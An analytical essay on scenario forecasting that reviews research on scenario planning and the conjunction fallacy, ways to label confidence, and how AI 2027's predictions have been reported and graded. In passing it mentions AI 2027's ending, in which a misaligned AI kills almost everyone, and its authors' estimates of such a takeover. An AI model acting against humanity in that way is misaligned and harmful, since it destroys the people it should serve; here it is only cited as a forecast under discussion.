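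Consultants recommend writing several scenarios to reduce overconfidence, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, reported four experiments, two on the width of people's confidence ranges and two on whether their beliefs were consistent with one another. In the experiments on ranges, business students forecast quantities they had chosen themselves, such as a profit margin or market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because a detailed story makes a remote possibility feel more likely and so can persuade an overconfident manager to take it seriously.

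That is a reasonable account of how scenarios could help, but the students' wider ranges are weak evidence for it. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker had no control group. They also describe a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek that had one and found the opposite. Psychology students forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead, and those who had used scenarios were more confident than those who had not. The students in the two studies differed in how well they knew the subjects they were forecasting, which might explain the conflicting results.

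Phadnis and colleagues then tested experts making real decisions. At workshops run for American transport agencies, executives and officials judged whether to build particular roads, railways and port facilities to meet needs over the next 30 years. The researchers assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. The experts discussed that scenario in a group and judged the investments again, then saw how the investments fared in all the scenarios and judged them a third time.

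Experts changed 55% of their judgements at one workshop and 70% at another, counting changes in either the recommendation or their confidence in it. Average confidence barely changed, and at the second workshop it was 0.811 before and 0.814 after. But investments gained support from experts who had found them useful in their assigned scenario and lost support from those who had not. These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Still, the pattern is a warning to anyone who plans with a single narrative, since even experts tend to adjust their plans to the future they have just studied.

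Tetlock found a more serious problem when he tried scenario exercises on political experts, as he describes in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the economics site Econlib (2006), he had them imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%, although only one of the outcomes could happen. The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised the probabilities of events that did not occur.

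The experts who made this mistake most were specialists in the country concerned who were also "foxes", Tetlock's term for open-minded forecasters who don't rely on one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who do rely on one, but here the hedgehogs were less prone to the mistake because they tend to dismiss strange possibilities. Canada didn't break up, so the exercise favoured people who dismissed the idea. The foxes might have done better in a future with more upheaval, although a total of 158% would have been wrong whatever happened.

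### Whether readers mean something else

People who find the longer story more likely may not be making a mistake. A reader may think she is being asked how likely something like the detailed scenario is. She may take "relations are suspended" to mean "suspended without an invasion". Or she may think the question is how likely a suspension would be if there were an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman tested several such readings, starting with the idea that people take the shorter description to exclude the added detail. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. When the researchers changed the shorter option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students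 still rated the longer description as more likely. Doctors made the same error about patients' symptoms, and 60 of the 62 who were asked said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

To test the conditional reading, the researchers asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher answer to the second question, and those students' answers to it averaged 45%. A new group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average answer of 59%. The students who made the error were therefore not simply answering the conditional question, though they may have started from it and adjusted too little.

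People also make the error when nobody uses the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with a green added at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because it had a higher share of green.

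These tests rule out misreading as a general explanation, but they used other problems, and Tversky and Kahneman do not report asking the Istanbul forecasters how they understood their problem. All their descriptions were at most a few lines long. A reader of a scenario as long as *AI 2027* has much better reason to take it to mean "something like this", and Alexander encouraged that reading by telling people to treat it as a fast scenario from a wider range. A reader who gives "something like *AI 2027*" a higher probability than the exact story makes no error, but nobody can check that probability until the reader says which events would count.

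### What an author can do about it

The health survey suggests that estimating the broad outcome before thinking about any particular story isn't enough to prevent the error. The students estimated how many men had had heart attacks before answering the combined question, and most still got it wrong. When a new group also had to estimate the added detail first, by saying what percentage of the men were over 55, the share making the error fell from 65% to 31%.

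Asking for numbers of people also reduced the error. When students were told that the survey covered 100 men and were asked how many fitted each description, 25% made the error. Combining both changes reduced it to 11%. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that many such biases disappear when people work with frequencies. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, reviews the debate. The survey results support his view that frequencies have a large effect, but using them alone did not eliminate the error.

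Before starting the story, a scenario's author should estimate how many futures out of 100 or 1,000 include the outcome, how many include each important detail, and how many include all of them together. If her number for the combination is higher than her number for the outcome, she can see that her estimates are inconsistent. She should write the numbers down and give a reason for any later change. Thinking of a new route to the outcome is a good reason, but the story seeming more real to her is not.

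Read the Sequences adds that the forecasters in Istanbul should have asked how likely the two countries were to suspend relations for any reason, and should have treated each "and" as lowering the probability. The advice is sound, but the essay doesn't test whether following it improves forecasts. Listing reasons might even make forecasts worse, since thinking through the possibilities led Tetlock's experts to assign probabilities that added up to 158%.

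Describing the alternatives in as much detail as the main story should remove its unfair advantage. If imagining a Carter victory makes it seem likelier, then imagining a Ford victory just as vividly ought to balance it. Neither Carroll nor Phadnis and colleagues tested this directly. The closest evidence is that the transport experts, after seeing several scenarios, preferred more flexible ways of investing, which is sensible when the future is uncertain. But Tetlock also gave his experts a full set of vivid alternatives, so an author who uses this remedy has to check that her probabilities add up to 100%.

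Making the probabilities add up to 100% removes the contradiction but not necessarily the bias. Suppose an expert gives 60% to Canada staying as it is, 25% to Quebec leaving and 15% to a wider break-up. After a day of imagining how the country could fall apart, she gives 60%, 55% and 43%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives 38%, 35% and 27%. Her probability that nothing changes has fallen from 60% to 38%, even though she has only imagined scenarios. She would do better to go back to her original numbers and change them only where she had learned something.

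The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based groups in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US government agency that funds intelligence research. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to no training, scenario training or probability training. Both courses took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, but also not to overpredict change or let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and extend trends.

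Over the first year, forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and those with probability training did better still, but the gains were modest. Among people working alone, the average Brier score (on a scale from 0 to 2) for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The scenario course taught several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the rule about totals contributed. The questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so the experiment is also weak evidence about forecasts of the next decade. It does suggest that checking past frequencies is a better use of an author's spare time than adding another scenario.

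An author who applies the 100% rule to her own scenarios must also assign some probability to futures she hasn't described. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that none of her four scenarios will happen, their probabilities should add up to 50%, and she should assign the other 50% to "something else".

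## Telling readers how much confidence each part deserves

A story presents a firm prediction and a guess in the same way. *AI 2027* has the stock market rising 30% in 2026 and an AI killing almost everyone in mid-2030, and a reader can't tell from the wording which of these the authors believe more. The AI Futures Project has acknowledged the problem, saying it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a narrative. A story also doesn't show which details the outcome depends on, so critics can focus on ones that hardly matter.

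A scenario's wording can be much more confident than its authors are. On AXRP, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at under 50%, and thought many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He also said they hadn't thought much about the exact timing of the takeover, though the racing ending has the AI release its weapons in mid-2030.

Max Harms, who admired the scenario, discussed it in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He read *AI 2027* as predicting a strong chance that all humans would be "(effectively) dead" within six years. "Effectively" could include people who are alive but have permanently lost control. Lifland considers that outcome possible, because keeping humans alive would require very little from an AI.

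### Marking confidence without spoiling the story

The simplest device is a marked boundary, like the note *AI 2027* has between its entries for late 2026 and January 2027. It works for people who read from the top, but someone who starts at the ending or sees one paragraph quoted elsewhere will miss it. An author can easily fix this by repeating a few words, such as "story, low confidence", in the heading of every entry after the boundary. She can also switch from numbered predictions to prose at the boundary.

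Notes and boxes have room for more explanation. The AI Futures Project recommends them, along with supplements, for showing confidence and for separating the important details from the rest. In the *AI 2027* box about the theft of OpenBrain's model, for example, it writes that it thinks Chinese intelligence would have compromised the company for years by that point. It then says it "imagines" the theft itself, in which an insider helps to copy the model in 25 pieces from 25 servers. A careful reader can tell the belief from the illustration. But many people skip notes, so a caveat that changes the meaning of the whole forecast shouldn't be in one.

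A probability can also go in the margin, where it doesn't interrupt the story. *AI 2027* has a side panel of figures that change as the reader scrolls, but these describe what happens in the story, not how likely it is to happen in the world. An author who puts "38%" beside the nationalisation of AGI has to specify what the number is conditional on. It could be the chance of nationalisation if everything earlier in the story has happened. If those earlier events have a 10% chance, the chance of the whole sequence is only 3.8%. Or 38% could be the chance that the United States nationalises AGI by any route, which is a much bigger claim. Writing "38%, given the story so far" makes the first meaning clear. Only the main turning points should have probabilities, because too many numbers in the margin also make the scenario hard to read.

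Words can replace numbers if the author defines them. Anthropic didn't define "we expect", so Redwood Research had to guess the probability. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog recommended a fixed vocabulary like those intelligence analysts use, in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. An author might define "likely" as 60% to 80% and use it only in that sense. This works better in the notes than in the story, where characters need to call things likely without making a forecast.

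Writing two endings shows that an author is unsure, but not how unsure. Readers of *AI 2027* learn that the team thinks the race is more likely than the slowdown, but not how much more likely, or how likely it is that neither happens. Two endings of similar length can easily seem equally likely. Harms thought the slowdown ending depended on "wildly optimistic miracles". He didn't object to writing it, but he wanted authors to flag such an ending as an exercise in hope. An author could give a probability for each outcome, for example 45% for something like the race, 10% for something like the slowdown and 45% for neither.

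A dated change log shows how stable a forecast has been. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project reconstructed one for Kokotajlo and Lifland in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives some of Kokotajlo's entries.

| Date of forecast | His median for AGI | What the entry is based on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | A guess from his 30% for human-level AI by 2040 |
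| Early 2020 | 2050 | A guess from his 40% for the same event |
| November 2020 | 2030 | His date for a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His later recollection |
| November 2023 | 2027 | His date for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs |
| February 2025 | 2028 | A stated median for AGI |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A stated median for AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | A stated median for AGI |

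In the log, his median moved 40 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2020, and then moved by only a few years in either direction. Several entries concern different milestones, so part of the movement may come from the change of question. In Lifland's own log, his median falls from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, with the comment that he forgets why. A forecaster should therefore write each entry on the day, giving the milestone, the statistic (mode or median), the number and a sentence of explanation.

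### A label for each part

The labels below combine these devices for an invented forecast that has 20 checkable predictions for 2027.

> These 20 predictions cover January to December 2027. Each has a probability and a grading rule. We expect about 14 to come true. An outside grader will publish the results in February 2028.

> From January 2028 on, this is a story about one way events could go, and we don't expect it to happen as written. In the story, AI automates AI research in 2029, which we think is the single most likely year (15%), though our median is 2032. We would defend the order of the main events (listed in note 1). The names, conversations and exact dates are there to make the story readable. We last changed this on 3 December 2026, and the log has earlier versions and our reasons for changing them.

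The "14" is the sum of the 20 probabilities. Readers can see from it that the forecasters expect about six failures, so a critic who finds three hasn't shown that the forecast is bad. The second label puts the mode and the median next to each other so that a journalist who copies one will probably see the other. Both labels are short enough to include in an excerpt.

An author can test a label before publishing by showing the labelled story to a few people who know nothing about the project and asking how likely they think she considers its main event. If they answer 60% and she believes 15%, the label has failed, even if it is accurate.

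### Whether scenarios should have probabilities at all

In 2000 the United Nations' climate panel published scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without stating how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that decision-makers would then supply their own odds, although they knew less about the subject than the people who wrote the scenarios.

Readers who assign their own odds to scenarios may do it badly. Suppose a report has two scenarios in which AI progress is slow and one in which it is fast. A reader with no other information may treat the three as equally likely and give fast progress a 33% chance. If the authors split the fast scenario into two versions, that reader would give it 50%, although nothing about AI has changed. Readers may also favour the most detailed scenario, because added detail tends to make an event feel more likely. Critics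 of scenarios without probabilities add that long-range energy projections have been systematically overconfident, and that a few vivid storylines can narrow the range of futures people consider.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the emissions scenarios, disagreed with Schneider. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, while future emissions depend on what societies choose to do. Many scenario planners share their view that anyone who assigns a probability is claiming knowledge nobody has. A probability can also undermine planning, because officials who read that a scenario has a 5% chance may ignore it, even though a 5% chance of a disaster is usually worth preparing for.

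Part of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the probability is for. Readers learn very little from the probability of one detailed story, but they can learn more from the probability of a broad class of futures, such as all those in which AI automates AI research before 2030. An author can therefore give a probability for the class and use the story as an example of it.

Grübler and Nakićenović were right that nobody can check a scenario's probability against frequencies, so readers should treat it as a statement of the author's belief. But someone who calls a story their best guess, as the *AI 2027* team did, has already claimed that it is more likely than its rivals, and leaving out the number only makes that claim vaguer. Leaving it out is much easier to justify for a set of scenarios meant for testing policies, because the writers may have no view about which is most likely.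 They should then warn readers not to work out odds by counting scenarios.

The Bank of England has moved away from what Schneider wanted. For decades it published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, whose coloured bands spread out from the present and are together meant to contain the outcome nine times out of ten. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and advised it to drop the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, added little that the Bank couldn't convey more directly, and received little public attention. He recommended publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast instead.

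The Bank has since used scenarios more. Its Monetary Policy Report of May 2025 included two alongside the central projection. In one, weak demand brought inflation down faster, and in the other, wage and price growth proved more persistent. These scenarios show why inflation might miss the forecast, which a band of colour can't do, and they let the Bank explain how it might respond.

Bernanke's advice is a weak argument against putting probabilities on AI scenarios. The Bank still publishes a central forecast that anyone can check within months, and its decades of past errors show people how wrong it tends to be. A forecaster writing about superintelligence has neither. She can still follow the Bank's approach by publishing her distribution of dates with two short scenarios, one explaining why AGI might come early and the other why it might come late.

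### How a mode became a delay

The most public labelling failure so far concerned a single year. The next table shows an invented forecaster's probabilities for when AGI will arrive, published in April and revised the following January. The probability in the last row is spread thinly over many years.

| Year | April | Total so far | January | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
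| 2028 | 15% | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% | 13% | 38% |
| 2030 | 7% | 52% | 8% | 46% |
| 2031 | 6% | 58% | 6% | 52% |
| Later or never | 42% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

In April the forecaster's modal year is 2027 and her median year is 2030. By January both have moved one year later, to 2028 and 2031. A journalist who compares April's mode with January's median will report a delay of four years, and would have reported three even if her forecast hadn't changed.

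Something similar happened to *AI 2027*. At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model of AI timelines, and newspapers reported it as a delay in the predicted destruction of humanity. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* contrasted automated coding in 2027 with a new date in the 2030s, and gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, whose headline the Guardian also used, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. Yet the Independent also quoted a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which should have prevented the comparison with 2027.

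The AI Futures Project published its correction on 27 January 2026. It said some articles had implied that the authors were confident AI would reach a major milestone in 2027. Several had compared the old mode with the new model's output or with Kokotajlo's new median. They had also attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site stated next to the dates that they came from Lifland's settings. The team still changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings, because he was the better-known author.

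The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, but they exaggerated by how much. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 at publication to December 2030, a shift of between two and three years. Lifland told AXRP that their modal year was still around 2028 or 2029, so the mode had moved by a year or two. He estimated that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. And the delay soon shrank. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project reports, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.)

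The AI Futures Project had made the mistake an easy one. Its correction admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In the original, the second sentence calls the scenario the team's best guess, and a footnote to that sentence explains that the story showed "something like our mode" and that the team's medians were somewhat later. A box then describes the pace of events during 2027 as roughly the team's median guess. Readers had to combine the footnote with the box to learn that the explosion's start date was a mode and its speed was a median. Even someone checking the scenario's predictions closely thought it was faster than the authors' mode, until one of them replied that it was only faster than their median.

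Harms had predicted this in April 2025, when he expected people to look back on the scenario and call it too fast. In comments published by MIRI, he said he wished the authors had warned of this more visibly. He observed that forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, had the same shape at the time, peaking around the end of 2027 with a median in 2031.

"Mode" is also confusing because it can mean either the most likely year for AGI or a story made by choosing the most likely next step each time. Such a story can reach AGI well before the most likely year. Suppose AGI requires two stages, and each independently takes one year with a probability of 40%, two years with 30%, or three years with 30%. The most likely length of each stage is one year, so the step-by-step story reaches AGI in two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 16%. The most likely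 total is four years, at 33%, because three combinations add up to four.

Adding medians has a similar effect. Lifland's median for an automated coder was about 2032, and his median for AGI was about 2035. Yet he told AXRP that his median for the time between the two was about 1.25 years. Someone who added that to 2032 would wrongly conclude that he expected AGI in 2033. Someone can make the same mistake with the AI Futures Project's model by running it once with every setting at its median and treating the result as the median date. An author who publishes a date should say which of these calculations produced it.

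The title probably caused more misunderstanding than any footnote could correct, because far more people see a title than read a scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to people focusing on the date more than the team had anticipated. He didn't entirely regret this, because many readers concluded that AGI could come soon, which was part of the message. Others fixated on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. An author who wants people to discuss the order of events, or the choices governments will face, should keep the year out of the title.

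### A warning and a recommendation

Authors don't always intend a dated story as a forecast. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an imagined account of how AI could damage the economy. Citrini labelled it a scenario, not a prediction, but commentators still linked it to a fall in share prices soon afterwards.

Timing alone doesn't show that the scenario caused the fall, because share prices respond to a lot of news at once. Better evidence would be that the companies it described as losers fell more than similar companies it left out, within hours of investors reading it and with no other news about those companies. Even if the scenario did move prices, investors could have fully accepted its label, which describes how much the author believes it. Suppose an investor reads the story and decides that a 40% crash is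 two percentage points more likely than she had thought. Her expected loss rises by 0.8% of her holdings, which is a reason to sell a little even though she still considers the crash very unlikely. Others may sell because they expect her to.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out on 9 July 2026, has a different labelling problem. It is a recommendation, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", in which a verified agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. But it has the same form as *AI 2027*, with a year in the title followed by a dated story. In the earlier title, the year was the one the team thought most likely for AGI, though they hoped to be wrong, while 2040 is the year until which they would like superintelligence to wait, though they think it probably won't.

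In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the team behind Plan A gives it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. The team deserves credit for giving such low numbers, since advocates have an obvious reason to make their proposal sound likelier than it is. "Something like it" still needs a definition, because some readers might count a loose agreement to share safety research and others might not.

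A plan of this kind also includes real forecasts, which depend on governments adopting it. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037. If the two countries never sign the agreement, nobody can grade these forecasts, and 20% unemployment in 2036 would not be evidence against them. A recommended future therefore needs separate labels for what the author wants, how likely she thinks it is, and what she expects to follow if it happens.

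### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can make it more or less likely to come true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the first case, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* persuades an AI company to tighten its security, and China then can't steal the company's model, the prediction of a theft will have been wrong partly because the company believed it.

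In another footnote to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project denied that it was mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and said it hoped the scenario would not happen. The scenario could still influence events, whatever the intention behind it. A story in which China steals American AI and both countries race could persuade officials on each side that the other is about to race and that they should start first. It could just as easily persuade them to negotiate.

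Most forecasts have too few readers to matter in this way, but *AI 2027* may have enough. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee. This is evidence that he reached powerful people, but not that he changed what any of them did.

A forecaster who expects people to react has to decide which probability to publish. Let *p* be the probability she announces and *f*(*p*) the true probability of the event once people have heard her. Her announcement is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose a theft of AI models has a 60% chance if she says nothing, and every ten points she announces lead companies to take precautions that lower the chance by five. Then

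*f*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

Suppose companies adjust their security in response to a forecaster's estimate of the chance of theft. If she announces 60%, the chance falls to 30% and she looks alarmist. If she announces 40%, the chance becomes 40% and she is right. The higher forecast is less accurate but protects companies better, so a forecaster who wants to prevent thefts has a reason to exaggerate.

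When predicting an event makes it more likely, more than one forecast may be accurate. In Merton's example, if a respected analyst gives the bank a 5% chance of failing, its customers stay calm and the bank probably survives. If she says 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and it probably fails. A good record on questions like this therefore reflects the analyst's influence as well as her knowledge.

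In practice nobody knows *f*, but a forecaster can publish both the probability she would give if nobody acted on her forecast and the probability she gives after allowing for reactions. For the theft, these would be 60% and 40%. If the theft doesn't happen, a grader should mark the prediction as failed, but can look for evidence that the warning mattered, such as a company citing the forecast as its reason for changing its security. Without such evidence, the forecaster shouldn't get credit for preventing the theft, because anyone whose warning doesn't come true could claim the same.

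Near-term predictions are usually less likely to affect the outcomes they describe. Companies have already ordered the chips and signed the contracts for data centres that will open next year, so a forecast of those centres' power use is unlikely to change it. Investment further ahead depends partly on what investors expect, so a widely read forecast of rapid growth could help to fund that growth. The long-range part of *AI 2027* depends most on what a few governments and companies decide, and they have years to read the scenario before making those decisions.

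## How the near-term parts of past forecasts have done

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and graders can now check most of it. The most systematic check, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), sorts 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024 into three grades.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Claims | Share correct |
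| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row differs from the published totals, which list 8 claims as partly correct and 6 as wrong. A reader noticed the error but gave the number of claims as 37, although the rows add up to 35. The grader says he recorded 33 claims himself and found two more for 2022 with the help of an AI model, so he may have added those two to the rows and forgotten to update the totals.

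The share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Some fall is likely in a story where each year builds on guesses about the year before, but there are too few claims to measure it well. If chance alone had decided which 14 of the 25 claims for those two years were correct, 2022 would have had at least seven correct claims about 11% of the time. With half a point for each partly correct claim, the decline is smaller, from 83% to 70% to 56%.

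One person graded all 35 claims in roughly an hour, mostly by intuition. He changed several grades after showing them to Lifland, who didn't check them all carefully. Other people disagree with some of the grades. The grader thought one of the most impressive claims was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier told Kokotajlo that companies did train some bigger ones that year. The grader also thought the claim that hype would begin to fade in 2024 was one of the worst, while a reader thought it was exactly right. Changing one 2024 grade from wrong to correct raises that year's share of correct claims by six percentage points.

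The grader also scored each claim's difficulty, from 1 for something people generally knew already to 5 for something no trend pointed to. He multiplied this by 0, 1 or 2 for correctness, and the average was 3.37 out of 10. He took this method from the research consultancy Arb. An obvious claim that comes true earns only 2 points, so padding a forecast with such claims raises its share of correct claims but lowers its average score.

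There is no comparable count for 2025 and 2026, only Kokotajlo's own review in his interview with Collier. He had predicted that AI agents able to browse the web and work for long periods would appear in 2025, and that AI assistants would finally take off in 2026. He was right about both but wrong about how companies would build the agents. He expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A grader who marked the explanation as well as the outcome would therefore call the 2025 prediction only partly correct.

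Kokotajlo's biggest miss was AI propaganda. In the essay, propaganda and AI censorship grow from 2024 to 2026 until Western liberals and conservatives use separate online systems. He concedes that he was probably wrong, but thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without outsiders knowing, since people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He was too cautious about chatbots, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, when by his account there are already billions.

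### The pace of AI 2027

On 12 February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, using evidence up to the end of that year. It gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. For example, the leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, and the team put the pace multiplier for valuation at 44%. Overall, the team estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

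| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Task horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the forecast | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
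| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Grows during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the team had thought it was at the start |
| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The task horizon forecast has two grades because the team had shared a mistaken graph. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model. The lower grade is a fairer measure of the forecast readers saw, while the higher one is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

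Apart from the benchmark's faults, the grade for SWE-bench Verified depends on which score is used. The team's score of 74.5% means that 19% of the predicted 13-point rise happened, while the 82% reported in *Checking in on AI-2027* means that 77% of it did. The two sources also differ on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, which *Checking in on AI-2027* lists at 80% in August, or 62% of the rise.

Pace is also volatile early in a scenario. If the scenario reaches a milestone after four months and the world reaches it after five, the pace is 80%. If the scenario takes twenty months and the world twenty-one, the same one-month delay gives a pace of 95%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) compared the scenario with reality in mid-July 2025, when only about 13% of the time to the scenario's self-improving AI of June 2027 had passed. By the autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* reported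 that AI had easily beaten the scenario's August target for using a computer, but about a month late.

### How averaging changes the answer

The overall grade depends on how the team combines the fifteen predictions, because seven of them concern computing power. Combining categories gives a grade between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

| Category | Predictions | Pace of each |
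| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 7 | 0.95 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 0.50 |
| Revenue and valuation | 2 | 0.80 |
| Speed-up of AI research | 2 | 0.20 |

The four categories have a mean of 0.61 and a median of 0.65, while the fifteen predictions have a mean of 0.71 and a median of 0.80. If the forecaster had written one prediction about computing power instead of seven, the mean over predictions would have been 0.55, even with the same developments in AI.

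The AI Futures Project prefers the average over categories because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power companies will have. That is a good reason, but any average can hide slow growth in one input behind fast growth in another. If AI research needs both more chips and better AI assistants, a surplus of chips may not make up for weak assistants. A grader should publish the result for each category next to the average.

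The software entrepreneur Steve Newman made a similar criticism. He argued that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which aren't directly related to what AI can do in the real world. He thought the speed-up of AI research was the most important part of the forecast, and the team had estimated its pace at only 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was so low mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. Suppose they had predicted that AI would go from making research 1.3 times faster to making it 1.6 times faster, a gain of 0.3. They later learn that it started at 1.1 and has now reached 1.35. Measured from the old starting point, AI has made 0.05 of the predicted gain, or 17%. Measured from the new one, it has made 0.25, or 83%. (The speed-ups in this example are invented.)

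Newman corrected his article after their comments. He was right that the speed-up matters most, because almost everything in *AI 2027* after 2026 depends on it. The 17% mostly reflects an error about the present rather than the rate of change, but the error still counts against the scenario, because a scenario that starts too far ahead will reach its milestones too early.

### Why the estimate rose

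By July 2026 the team had raised its overall estimate to about 75%. On 16 August the AI Futures Project published a forecast update with an estimate of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method.

Revenue is part of the reason. In *AI 2027* the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Valuations had also caught up by the spring, when Lifland judged them about on trend.

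The team also changed what it graded. It removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power because they were old, and began grading the speed-up from public AI systems separately from the speed-up inside companies. Removing SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been surprisingly slow, would tend to raise the average, while removing computing power, which was mostly on pace, would tend to lower it. So the rise from 65% doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up in 2026. Showing that would require a second score that keeps every prediction.

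In the same update, the team found that its forecasts for 2026 had mixed accuracy. It thought the early-2026 entry, about AI automating coding, was very close to what happened. The mid-2026 entry, in which China pools its AI projects and makes computing power a priority, was more of a miss, since the team would probably have heard if this had happened. The team also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as OpenBrain is by that point in the story. The gap between American and Chinese models was closer to the forecast, at about four months on one measure compared with six in the scenario.

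### Authors marking their own work

The descriptive claims have no multiplier, and in February the AI Futures Project judged most of them to be on pace. Some of those judgements were easy to defend because the wording was loose or the claim was already true at publication. For others, the team judged the general idea of a prediction rather than its details. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that people would give instructions to coding agents through Slack or Teams. The team did not see especially heavy use of either but still called the passage fairly accurate, because people were letting agents work more independently.

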